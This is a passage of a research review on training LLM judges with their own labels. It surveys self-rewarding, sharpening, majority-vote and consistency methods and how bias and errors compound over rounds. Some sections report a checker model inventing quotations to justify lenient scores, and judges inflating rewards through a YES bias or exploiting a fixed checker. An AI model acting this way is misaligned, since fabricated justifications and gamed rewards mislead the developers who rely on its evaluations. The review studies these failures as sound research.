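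The last possible source of gains is generalisation. The judge uses the same weights for every pair, so training on one pair changes its verdicts on others. A judge that is right about most pairs for a sound reason may learn to apply that reason more consistently and correct some of its mistakes, but it may equally learn to apply a bad reason more consistently. We can't tell from the calculation which will happen, and this is the main reason it can't prove that a self-labelled judge never improves.

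### When checking is easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by filtering its own answers. Let $J(f)$ now be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, and $f[w_g]$ the same model's answers after a checker $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, the model checks its own answers. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model check each answer once. Qwen-1.5 7B answered 53.2% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correctly. The answers that passed its own written check were right about four points more often. If fine-tuning copies the filtered answers with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the next model improves by at least this gap minus $\varepsilon$.

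The gap varied widely by task. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model, including the 72-billion-parameter one, which answered 41% correctly. Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so the check adds little. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and 25.8% of its filtered answers were correct. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model also couldn't usefully check its own mathematics.

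Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the model checked answers with a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", instead of written reasoning, the gap vanished after one round. Part of the first-round improvement was spurious. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more than their gap predicted because fine-tuning had taught them the answer format the test required.

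The results also suggest why the gap closes. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to get a question right on the first try, but less likely to get it right at least once in many tries. It had settled on wrong answers to some questions and no longer produced the occasional correct one. It also lost variety when a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers, but not when the researchers filtered them using the true answers. So the loss came from errors in the checking rather than from repeated training itself.

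Song and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024 that answer questions, not models trained to judge. To apply their idea to a judge, we can treat each judgment as the answer and ask whether the model checks judgments better than it makes them. It has no such advantage with a bare verdict, because checking whether "A is better" is correct is the same task as deciding whether A is better, so a verdict is like a trivia answer in this respect. Written reasoning leaves more room for an advantage, since a model may notice a mistake in an argument that it would have made when writing one. A self-labelled judge should therefore stop improving at least as soon as the models in these experiments did, though the experiments didn't test judges.

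A closed gap also doesn't prove that the judge has reached a ceiling. The formula guarantees a minimum improvement but sets no maximum. When the gap is zero, it no longer guarantees any improvement, but generalisation could still raise the score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that practice on simple tasks might help with harder ones, but the only extra gains they saw in their experiments came from formatting.

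### Sharpening and the seed's favourite answer

Huang and colleagues describe more exactly what such a loop converges to. In what they call sharpening, the model assigns a self-reward to each of its own responses, and training shifts probability towards those with the highest self-reward. The self-reward could be the model's verdict as a judge, but their theorems cover a simpler case, where it is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. In that case, the fully sharpened model always produces the response that was most likely under the original model.

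Training a model on its own likeliest responses is useful because those responses can be hard to find. Picking the likeliest word at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest text. Finding that text is computationally intractable in the worst case, although calculating the probability of a given text is easy. In tests on seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses and kept the likeliest, which often beat word-by-word selection. Fine-tuning on such responses made part of the gain permanent.

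The original model limits the result in two ways. Its favourite response is the target, so sharpening helps only where that response is a good one, and Huang and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees this in advance. The favourite must also turn up among the samples. They measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

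where $y^*(x)$ is the favourite response to prompt $x$. If the favourite appears once in 1,000 samples, $C$ is 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C$. A method that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes get around this.

The theory implies that sharpening barely helps a judge that outputs only a verdict, although Huang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Such a judge has two possible responses, so the likelier one has a probability of at least one half and $C$ is at most 2. This makes sharpening easy, but a judge that always reports its likelier verdict is already giving the fully sharpened answer. That agrees with the earlier calculation that training on top verdicts only raises confidence. The same applies to scalar reward models trained on their own preferred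 answers, apart from any generalisation between pairs.

When a judge writes out its reasoning, its response includes that reasoning as well as the verdict. The number of possible responses is vast, and the verdict in a typical one may differ from the verdict the judge would reach most often or after its best reasoning. Sharpening can therefore change the judge's verdicts, so repeated self-labelling should have more room to improve this kind of judge than one that gives only a verdict.

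### A curve with a limit built in

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of training. They track two quantities. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of a single answer from the model. The verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is the same measure for an answer that the model selects from several after scoring them. Lower values count as better. Sun and colleagues assume that the difference between the two drives both of them down:

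$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b.$$

Here $t$ is training time, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to measured curves. The solver improves faster than the verifier ($\alpha > \beta$), so it catches up and the driving force dies away. The solution is an exponential approach to a limit:

$$U_s(t) \approx U_{s,\infty} + A e^{-k(\alpha - \beta)t}, \qquad U_{s,\infty} = \frac{\alpha U_{v,0} - \beta U_{s,0} + \alpha b/k}{\alpha - \beta},$$

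where $A$ is a constant and the subscript 0 marks starting values. On such a curve, each equal stretch of training brings a fixed fraction of the previous improvement. If uncertainty falls by 4 units in the first round and 2 in the second, it will fall by only 2 more, however long training continues.

Sun and colleagues report that this shape fits several models and datasets. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, for example, the gap closed at a rate roughly linear in its size, as the equations require. The fit makes the equations useful for describing a curve, but they aren't independent evidence that a limit exists, because the limit follows from their assumption that a shrinking gap drives the gains. They also imply, oddly, that if the verifier's starting point is fixed, a solver that starts out worse (a higher $U_{s,0}$) ends up better.

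The choice of measure is a bigger problem for judges, because uncertainty falls whenever a model becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. A judge that trained on its own top verdicts would look steadily better by this measure while its accuracy stayed the same. The verifier's lead is also partly automatic, because the selection rule discards low-scoring answers and then picks the one with the lowest uncertainty for its length. Sun and colleagues note that researchers can use error rates instead where correct answers are available, which would suit a judge with human-labelled test pairs. Like the other two theories, theirs describes a model that uses checking to learn to answer.

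In their model, better outside checks raise the final level, and a limited supply of outside data has about the same effect whether it arrives early or late.

### Early saturation in self-rewarding models

The self-rewarding models of 2024 were the first prominent test of these ideas with an LLM judge. Song and colleagues found saturation within two or three rounds, which they say matches what Yuan and colleagues saw. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Yuan's, write that existing self-rewarding methods suffered from "rapid saturation". They attribute this to training that mainly taught the model to write better answers and did little to improve its judging, so the answers soon improved beyond the model's ability to judge them.

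Wu and colleagues' remedy was meta-rewarding, in which the model also learns from grading its own judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. They report that the model's judging improved too.

This result supports the argument that a judge becomes the limit if it stays much the same while the writer improves, as Chu and colleagues later argued about frozen judges. But it weakens the argument that the earlier methods stalled because they had reached the starting model's limit, since the remedy went further without adding human labels during the loop. The model could evidently check judgments well enough to learn from doing so. The win rates are weak evidence about the judge because they measure the quality of the answers, and results from a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters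 are little guide to how soon a current one would level off.

### Plateaus in models that answer questions

More recent experiments follow models that solve problems over several rounds. They offer evidence about judges only by analogy, because the models aren't judging and the researchers already know the right answers. But the analogy is fairly close for judges that use labels by construction, because they too train on reasoning that reaches a known result.

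In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model the answers to mathematics problems it had failed in all eight attempts. They asked it for reasoning that led to each answer and kept the reasoning if the model could recover the answer from it. The model then practised with fewer and fewer of the steps shown. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared several loops, including their own method, HSIR, on medical and mathematics questions. HSIR looks for failed attempts in which the model reached the right answer midway and then abandoned it, and cuts off the reasoning after the right answer. It also discards repetitive reasoning.

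The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within each study. The first three rows are models trained with EvoCoT, and the rest are methods that Zhong and colleagues tested on three Qwen2.5 models.

| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCoT, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| EvoCoT, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |
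| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| IRPO | 62.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR, fine-tuning | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| HSIR, preference optimisation | 62.5 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 |

All three EvoCoT models had their highest average score in the second round, but two of the falls that followed are doubtful. The average gives equal weight to six tests, some of them tiny. Qwen2.5-7B improved on the three largest tests in the third round. Its average fell mainly because it solved two fewer problems on a 40-problem contest (a loss of five points) and one fewer on a 30-problem contest. A single test accounts for R1-Qwen-1.5B's whole fall. Only Llama's decline is convincing, because it dropped by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH, a harder set.

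Liu and colleagues also looked at why the loop stalls. Roughly 10% of the persistent failures were due to a wrong answer key. In others, the model couldn't build a valid argument even when given the answer, and either rejected it or attached it to unrelated reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop can help a model use knowledge from pre-training that it has trouble applying, but can't supply knowledge that pre-training left out. This is the hidden-knowledge account again, and it shows that the seed still has an influence when the label is correct, because the model has to produce reasoning worth keeping.

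The methods that Zhong and colleagues compared don't share a ceiling. STaR and IRPO stopped improving after two rounds, while ReST-EM and both versions of HSIR were still improving when the experiment ended. ReST-EM differs from STaR mainly in sampling ten solutions per question instead of one, and this raised the third-round score by almost five points. All the methods started with the same models and used the same known answers, so STaR's plateau reflected how it collected its training data, and the seed could support a higher score.

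Even so, the gains shrank quickly. HSIR with preference optimisation gained 8.4 points in the first round, then 1.3 and 1.2. A model's score could also stay flat on one task while falling on another. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with IRPO, its GSM8K score stayed near 92% in all three rounds, but its accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. With HSIR, its medical accuracy stayed at about 53.5%.

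### How high the ceiling might be

The claim that the seed sets a ceiling is hard to refute unless researchers estimate that ceiling before training, because any improvement could be attributed to knowledge the seed already had. A fair test could, for instance, measure the seed's accuracy by majority vote over many judgments in both answer orders, then check whether its successors beat that figure with a single judgment. For models that answer questions, researchers often count a question as within reach if at least one of many attempts is correct. That measure is useless for a judge choosing between two answers, since random guessing would almost certainly pick the right one at least once.

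Zhong and colleagues set an upper bound for fine-tuning in advance, and their method, HSIR, exceeded it on average. For the bound, they trained a version of each model on reasoning written for every question by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. These versions averaged 70.5, while HSIR with fine-tuning reached 71.3 after three rounds. HSIR beat the bound on mathematics at all three model sizes, but on medicine it only tied at the smallest size and fell short at the other two, by 5.3 points with the largest model. Medical questions depend more on facts, so this fits the pattern Song and colleagues found with trivia. A judge should likewise have more room to improve when it has to follow an argument than when it has to know whether a claim is true.

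The ceiling can also be far above the seed judge's starting score. The large Qwen-2 model nearly tripled its sudoku accuracy in one pass of filtering, before any training. The seed judge in a loop usually gives one quick verdict per pair, and may be much less accurate that way than it could be with more time. The ceiling argument is compatible with large gains if they shrink and eventually stop, but not with each round making an equally large gain possible in the next.

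The strict argument doesn't apply to labels set by construction, because its first premise no longer holds. Wang and colleagues' rule that the off-target answer is the worse one brings in outside information, because it relies on knowing which instruction each answer was written for, which the judge can't see. The rule applies to thousands of pairs and can correct the judge on any of them. How much this raises the ceiling depends on whether the difference built into the pairs resembles the differences people care about. A judge could learn to spot off-target answers perfectly and still be poor at choosing between two answers that are both on target.

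Chen and colleagues state as a general rule that a self-trained model's improvement "is bounded by the quality of the self-generated signal". They also observe that researchers working on the related problem of models that revise their own answers have largely stopped relying on the model's unaided criticism. Almost every new system in their survey bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a source. J-Zero, whose judge kept improving for ten rounds, is the best counterexample to an early ceiling, but it too drew its labels from the way the pairs were built. It is therefore evidence against a ceiling set by the seed alone, but not against a ceiling for judges trained purely on their own labels.

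## The case that unchecked rounds make the judge worse

On a third view, a self-labelled judge can end up worse than the seed, rather than just reaching a ceiling, because it learns from its own mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. When a judge makes the same kind of mistake on many pairs, its successor learns the mistake from the labels, makes it more consistently and passes it on through the labels for the next round. Chen and colleagues list such self-confirming loops among the typical failures of self-improving systems.

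Random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones. If a judge sometimes picks the wrong answer for no particular reason, its wrong labels have nothing in common, so the next judge trained on them has no pattern of error to learn.

### A length bias over three rounds

Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, and the seed judge favours long answers. It is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better, but only 40% of the time when the shorter one is, so its overall accuracy is 60%. A second judge is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

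In each round, both judges give three verdicts on every pair in a fresh pool, and their successors learn the majority verdict. If a judge is right about a pair with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

Suppose also that each successor is right exactly this often on new pairs of the same kind. The table shows the resulting percentages.

| Round | Biased judge, longer answer better | Biased judge, shorter answer better | Biased judge, overall | Biased judge picks the longer answer | Judge with random errors |
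|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 80.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 89.6 | 35.2 | 62.4 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 28.4 | 62.7 | 84.3 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 99.7 | 19.7 | 59.7 | 90.0 | 80.3 |

Majority voting pushes every probability away from one half. The judge with random errors moves toward 100% accuracy, while the biased judge moves toward always choosing the longer answer, which would make it right half the time. The biased judge's overall accuracy rises at first because it gains more on the pairs where its bias helps than it loses on the others. After two rounds it is slightly more accurate than the seed, although its bias has grown in both rounds.

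The outcome depends on how strong the bias is at the start. If the seed were right 55% of the time when the shorter answer was better, the same procedure would gradually remove the bias. The procedure makes the judge worse only where the judge's usual verdict is wrong, which is also where sharpening fails.

### Why confident mistakes do the most damage

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, analysed this effect in models that solve mathematics problems and reward their own answers. In one common scheme, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_m$ be the share of answers that match the majority and $p_t$ the share that are correct. When the majority is right, all of the rewards are right. When it is wrong, the share of wrong rewards is

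$$p_m + p_t,$$

because the majority answers earn 1 instead of 0 and the correct ones earn 0 instead of 1. If ten of 16 answers agree on the same mistake and four are correct, 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Stronger agreement on a mistake therefore makes the rewards less accurate. A model that gives the same answer every time earns the maximum, whether or not the answer is right.

A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the sample. In the same example, the wrong majority answers would get 0.625 each and the correct ones 0.25. This reduces the total error, but the wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the correct one.

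Tan and colleagues tested which kinds of reward error matter most by training a small Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupting the correct rewards in controlled ways. More error lowered the model's final performance, and enough of it made training collapse. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it pushes the model towards mistakes instead of only weakening the push towards correct answers.

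They also varied how closely the rewards followed the model's own predictions. Following them closely helped when the majority was right but reinforced the mistake when it was wrong. They then ran actual self-rewarding methods on the arithmetic problems. Reward errors built up over training and shifted towards undeserved rewards, which are the more harmful kind.

### A judge audited by its own copy

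*RecurSE* is the most direct test of these ideas on a judge. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning, and gives a YES or NO verdict on each criterion. It evaluates every answer eight times. A copy of the judge, updated in step with it, scores the reasoning in each evaluation, and training favours the evaluations that score above the group's average.

In one version, the copy also wrote YES or NO for each criterion, depending on whether it thought the judge had decided correctly. The reward was the share of YES answers. The RecurSE team describes the problem with this design as

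$$S = aU + bB + \varepsilon,$$

where $S$ is the reward, $U$ the quality of the judge's reasoning, $B$ the model's tendency to write YES, and $\varepsilon$ noise. The same weights produce both the judge's verdicts and the copy's. Training that makes the judge write YES more often therefore makes the copy do so too, and the reward rises even if the reasoning is no better.

In the other version, the copy gave each evaluation a single score from 0 to 4. The team compared the two versions from step 10 to step 100 of training, using 100 difficult prompts with human-verified labels.

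| Copy's output | Judge's share of YES verdicts | Reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 0.730 → 0.791 | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 |
| Score from 0 to 4 | 0.707 → 0.695 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 |

The reward rose more in the version where the judge learned nothing, so a developer who looked only at the rewards would have chosen the wrong design. However, the YES/NO judge did not get worse, as its accuracy stayed at 0.73. Separating the two output formats blocked one shortcut, but the team acknowledges that others may remain.

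The RecurSE paper cites several works on the risk that naive self-checking reinforces flawed reasoning and inflates rewards. One is Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which is about self-play against judges that have no reference answers.

### Four sources of reward for the same judge

RecurSE also trained Qwen3.5-9B with three other sources of reward in place of the synchronised copy: a frozen copy of the untrained judge, a separate model with 27 billion parameters, and self-consistency, which rewarded an evaluation for agreeing with the majority of the judge's own verdicts. The table shows the judge's performance at the end of training.

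| Source of reward | Hard prompts (%) | HealthBench (%) | RubricBench (%) | CheckEval (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 60.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 0.422 |
| Synchronised copy | 75.9 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 0.345 |
| Frozen copy | 61.3 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 0.454 |
| Separate 27B model | 72.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 0.459 |
| Self-consistency | 56.5 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 0.435 |

The hard prompts come from the same kind of data as the training set. HealthBench tests agreement with physicians on medical criteria, RubricBench tests choices between two answers, and CheckEval measures how closely the judge's verdicts on news summaries follow people's ratings. The untrained judge scores 60.8% on the hard prompts, while both versions in the format experiment were already above 72% at step 10. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so the two sets of accuracies aren't comparable.

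Self-consistency, the purest form of self-labelling in the comparison, produced the clearest decline in a judge. The judge's accuracy on the hard prompts rose to 65.3% during training and then fell to 56.5%, 4.3 points below the untrained judge. The length example has the same rise and fall, but the paper doesn't identify a bias behind the self-consistency decline. The judge also lost three points on RubricBench but gained slightly on the other two tests.

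Judges can also get worse when the checker that rewards them stays fixed. The judge lost 6.5 points on HealthBench when the frozen copy supplied its reward, and 2.8 when the separate 27B model did. It may have learned to exploit the fixed checker's weaknesses, as J-Zero's Solver may have done with its frozen judge. A self-confirming loop can't explain these losses, because neither checker was learning from the judge.

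The RecurSE team concludes that the judge and its checker should train together. Using a synchronised copy of the judge as the checker worked best on the hard prompts, but using the separate 27B model worked better on RubricBench and CheckEval. On CheckEval, the judge trained with the synchronised copy scored above the untrained judge earlier in training but ended well below it.

In the last fifth of that run, the copy became lenient and gave mediocre evaluations 3 or 4 out of 4. It sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score, or wrote so much that it ran out of space before giving a score.

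Leniency is harmful here because of how the training uses the scores. Each evaluation's influence depends on

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. If all eight evaluations get 4, the judge learns nothing from them. If seven get 4 and one gets 3, the values are 0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the other, exactly as they would be if the last one had scored 0. A lenient checker can therefore turn a small, possibly arbitrary difference into a full-sized lesson.

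### Decline in models that write and judge

Other reports of decline come from models that answer questions and train on their own verdicts. These reports mostly measure the answers, so they show that training on the labels made the model's answers worse, but not that its judging got worse from round to round.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran self-rewarding training on two Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. They doubted that models this small could judge well in writing, so they scored each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from its probabilities:

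$$r(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the original one, so an answer scores well if training has made it more likely. As in Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model then trained on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt.

Llama-2's average accuracy on five sets of science, commonsense and mathematics questions fell from 49.35% to 48.00% after one round of self-labelling and 40.08% after two. Llama-3, a stronger model, went from 80.24% to 80.99% and then 80.71%. When a separate reward model and the known answers supplied the labels instead, Llama-2 rose to 59.35%, so repeated training alone didn't cause the drop.

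The paper attributes the decline to bias that accumulates in the rewards, but its evidence on judging fits unstable labels better. Wang, He and colleagues had successive versions of Llama-3 rank the same answers. The first two versions ranked only 39% of answer pairs the same way, and the next two 46%, while chance would give 50%. A judge that was repeating one mistake with growing confidence should agree with its predecessor more often. These figures also come from the model whose answers stayed about equally good, not the one that collapsed.

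Tan and colleagues saw a larger decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems. The table shows the model's average accuracy on six tests and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in eight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Known answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
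| Model acting as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Two models voting together | 37.5 | 52.8 |

The model's accuracy roughly halved when it acted as its own judge. Majority voting raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, but the model could then solve fewer of the problems in eight attempts. Song and colleagues found the same narrowing in their loops. Majority voting didn't cause a collapse in this experiment, but R-Zero, which also relies on majority votes, eventually declined. Tan and colleagues cite Shafayat and colleagues' *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) for the wider point that self-rewarded training is less stable and produces smaller gains than training on known answers.

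The damage can be erratic when there is no definite answer to vote on. In *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), six small models trained on their own judgments of translations and summaries. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score for news summaries, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 20.68 to 0.08, which means it had practically stopped writing usable summaries. Its French-to-English translation score fell from 24.32 to 11.46, but its German-to-English score rose slightly. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model got better at translating from all four languages tested and at summarising medical abstracts, yet its news-summary score fell from 16.44 to 7.49.

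The method appears to label and train only once, so these failures didn't need several rounds to develop. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably judge its own work better. The experiments are still a warning that the success of self-judging on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

### Ways to limit the damage

Wang, He and colleagues' remedy is to trust a label less when successive judges disagree. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that the current model and its predecessor rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Their method, CREAM, trains on each preference with weight $C$ and on the opposite preference with weight $1 - C$. If $m$ is the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, the loss and its derivative are

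$$L = -C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - C.$$

The derivative is zero when the model's confidence $\sigma(m)$ equals the consistency $C$. If $C$ is 73%, for example, training pulls the confidence towards 73%. With ordinary self-labels, $C = 1$, so training keeps pushing the confidence towards 100%.

With this change, Llama-2 still fell to 48.83% in the first round, but it reached 50.51% in the second, about ten points higher than without the change. Llama-3 rose to 83.37%. Successive Llama-3 models now agreed on 73% of the pairs, then 92%. Wang, He and colleagues also found that models trained with CREAM ranked answers more accurately than models trained without it, although accuracy never exceeded 70%.

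The gap between 92% consistency and at most 70% accuracy shows the remedy's weakness, which is that consistent labels can still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent from round to round, so the method would treat its labels as fully reliable. Comparison with an outside judge is less prone to this problem. When Wang, He and colleagues measured consistency against a separate reward model instead of the previous round's model, Llama-2 did better on four of the five question sets after one round.

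To address this, Tan and colleagues pool the votes of two models that train on different questions. An answer earns a high reward only if both models support it, and training puts less weight on majorities that look unreliable. The method reached 37.5% in the table above, close to the 38.9% from known answers. A confident mistake is less likely to appear in both models than in one, but pooling can't help with mistakes they share.

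*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards the judge for consistency within a single set of answers. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward is based on how many comparisons it wins. Each verdict then earns 1 if it agrees with the resulting ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Ou and colleagues also ran plain self-rewarding on the same model, without that method's usual initial fine-tuning, and it ended at 51.29%.

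Their experiments that removed parts of the system are more informative about decline. SERL normally ignores comparisons in which one answer is more than about 20% longer than the other, and gives shorter winners a larger reward. Without these rules, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) within a few rounds, while with them it stayed at around 600. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge became biased toward the second one, and the final win rate was 54.01%. Removing the judge's consistency reward resulted in a final win rate of 54.50%.

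These results support the amplification argument for two real biases and show that simple rules can limit both. But the people who designed the rules already knew that judges tend to favour long answers and answers in particular positions. The consistency reward can't detect a bias that nobody anticipated, because a judge that applies such a bias to every comparison agrees perfectly with its own ranking. Ou and colleagues report the quality of the answers but not the judge's accuracy, so it is unclear whether SERL's judge got better at recognising good answers or just became more consistent.

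## Whether fresh response pairs help when the judge labels them itself

Unlabelled response pairs are easy to produce, since any model can write two answers to a request. If a judge could improve by labelling these pairs itself, its developers could keep improving it by supplying more. Each fresh pair adds a new request and two new answers, but its label comes entirely from what the judge has already learned.

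Several teams have trained judges on the judges' own labels and tested the judges directly, instead of testing a model trained on those labels. Accuracy usually rose, sometimes by more than ten points. But all of these judges had first learned from labelled preferences, and most of the loops relabelled one pool of pairs instead of adding fresh ones. This makes it hard to tell how much fresh pairs contribute.

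### Relabelling the same pool

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, the method of He and colleagues, is close to the simplest possible loop. The judge first trains on a small labelled set, then labels every pair in a large unlabelled pool. Pairs that pass the 0.8 confidence threshold described earlier are added to the original labelled pairs. A new judge trains on the combined set for one pass and relabels the whole pool. In the paper's pseudocode, each round trains the previous judge further, but according to the appendix, every round actually restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting.

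For two of their three models, He and colleagues took about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. Some of these labels came from people and others from GPT-4. The third and smallest model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they gave it no labels and used a separate pool of 990,000 pairs. The table shows RewardBench scores, with the number of self-labelled training pairs in brackets.

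| | PairRM, 0.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied labels at the start | 0 | 175,000 | 43,750 |
| Seed judge | 58.03 | 52.44 | 68.83 |
| Round 1 | 68.69 (153,000) | 55.34 (135,000) | 78.98 (51,000) |
| Round 2 | 68.98 (198,000) | 62.24 (231,000) | 82.78 (247,000) |
| Round 3 | 70.12 (281,000) | 62.54 (228,000) | 84.19 (308,000) |
| All supplied labels, no self-labels | – | 65.76 | 86.21 |

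All three judges improved, and Llama closed almost 90% of the gap to a judge trained on every supplied label. A separate Llama run with 175,000 supplied labels and no self-labels scored 83.72, about half a point below the loop. The loop's 308,000 self-labels therefore improved the judge roughly as much as 131,000 more supplied labels would have. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two chat models started out no better than guessing at this task.

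The training set changed between rounds even though the pool stayed the same. Llama was confident about only 8% of the pool in the first round, 38% in the second and 47% in the third. At least 196,000 of the self-labelled pairs in its second training set were not in its first, so a reused pool can supply new training material for several rounds. Gemma's set stopped growing after the second round, and its score then rose by only 0.3 points. This suggests that the gains depend on newly admitted pairs, but the judge was also correcting old labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

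Longer training could also explain part of the improvement. Each judge was trained for one pass over its data, so the third-round Llama judge saw eight times as many examples as the seed, which may have been undertrained. Training on the supplied labels alone for the same number of steps would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

The category scores are mixed evidence on whether self-labels can correct a systematic mistake. Gemma's seed judge was right on only 36% of the Chat Hard pairs, well below chance, and stayed there after three rounds. He and colleagues explain that the Chat category favours long answers while Chat Hard favours short ones, and that a small model has trouble learning both. The loop didn't cause the problem, since training on all the supplied labels brought Gemma only to 37.5%. Llama's seed judge also started below chance, at 41%, but reached 59%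 by the third round. Its self-labels evidently didn't make the original mistake permanent, though every round also included the supplied labels.

### What a confidence threshold does

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 fresh pairs and gets 75% of them right, and its most confident 4,000 labels are 90% accurate. A confidence threshold that keeps only those 4,000 leaves 3,600 right labels and 400 wrong ones. It removes 2,100 wrong labels (84% of the mistakes) but also 3,900 right ones (52% of the correct labels).

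Whether the 400 remaining mistakes matter depends on how they are distributed. Imagine that the 4,000 pairs fall into 80 kinds, with 50 pairs of each. One kind might be pairs where one answer contains an arithmetic slip. Let $q$ be the share of labels within a kind that are right, and $s$ the probability that the successor gives to the truly better answer. The successor's average loss on that kind is

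$$-q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s = q$. The successor therefore gives the right verdict on a whole kind of pair whenever more than half of its labels are right.

If the mistakes are scattered at random, each kind has about five wrong labels out of 50. The chance that at least half of the labels in a given kind are wrong is about one in a trillion. A successor that learns one rule per kind will get every kind right, raising accuracy on such pairs from 90% to nearly 100%.

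Suppose instead that all 400 mistakes have the same cause, such as the judge preferring a long, padded answer to a short, correct one. Every label in eight of the 80 kinds would then be wrong. In those kinds $q$ is zero, so the successor learns to prefer the padded answer every time. It is still right on 90% of pairs overall, like its predecessor, but is more confident in its mistakes. Both sets of labels have the same overall accuracy, so a developer couldn't tell the two cases apart by measuring it.

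Training on confident pairs may also change the judge very little. When a judge trains further on its own labels, a label it gave with probability $p$ moves its score in proportion to $1-p$. A label at 95% confidence therefore has a ninth of the effect of one at 55%. If the judge is well calibrated, $1-p$ is also the chance that the label is wrong, so a confidence threshold that removes 84% of the expected mistakes also removes 84% of the training signal.

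Restarting from the original model, as He and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem because the new model isn't yet confident about anything. But training on the clear pairs mostly reproduces what its predecessor had learned. To do better, the new model has to generalize from clear pairs to unclear ones. Their confidence threshold of 0.8 was also stricter than necessary at first, because Gemma's seed judge was underconfident and many of its correct labels fell below it.

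### From clear pairs to close ones

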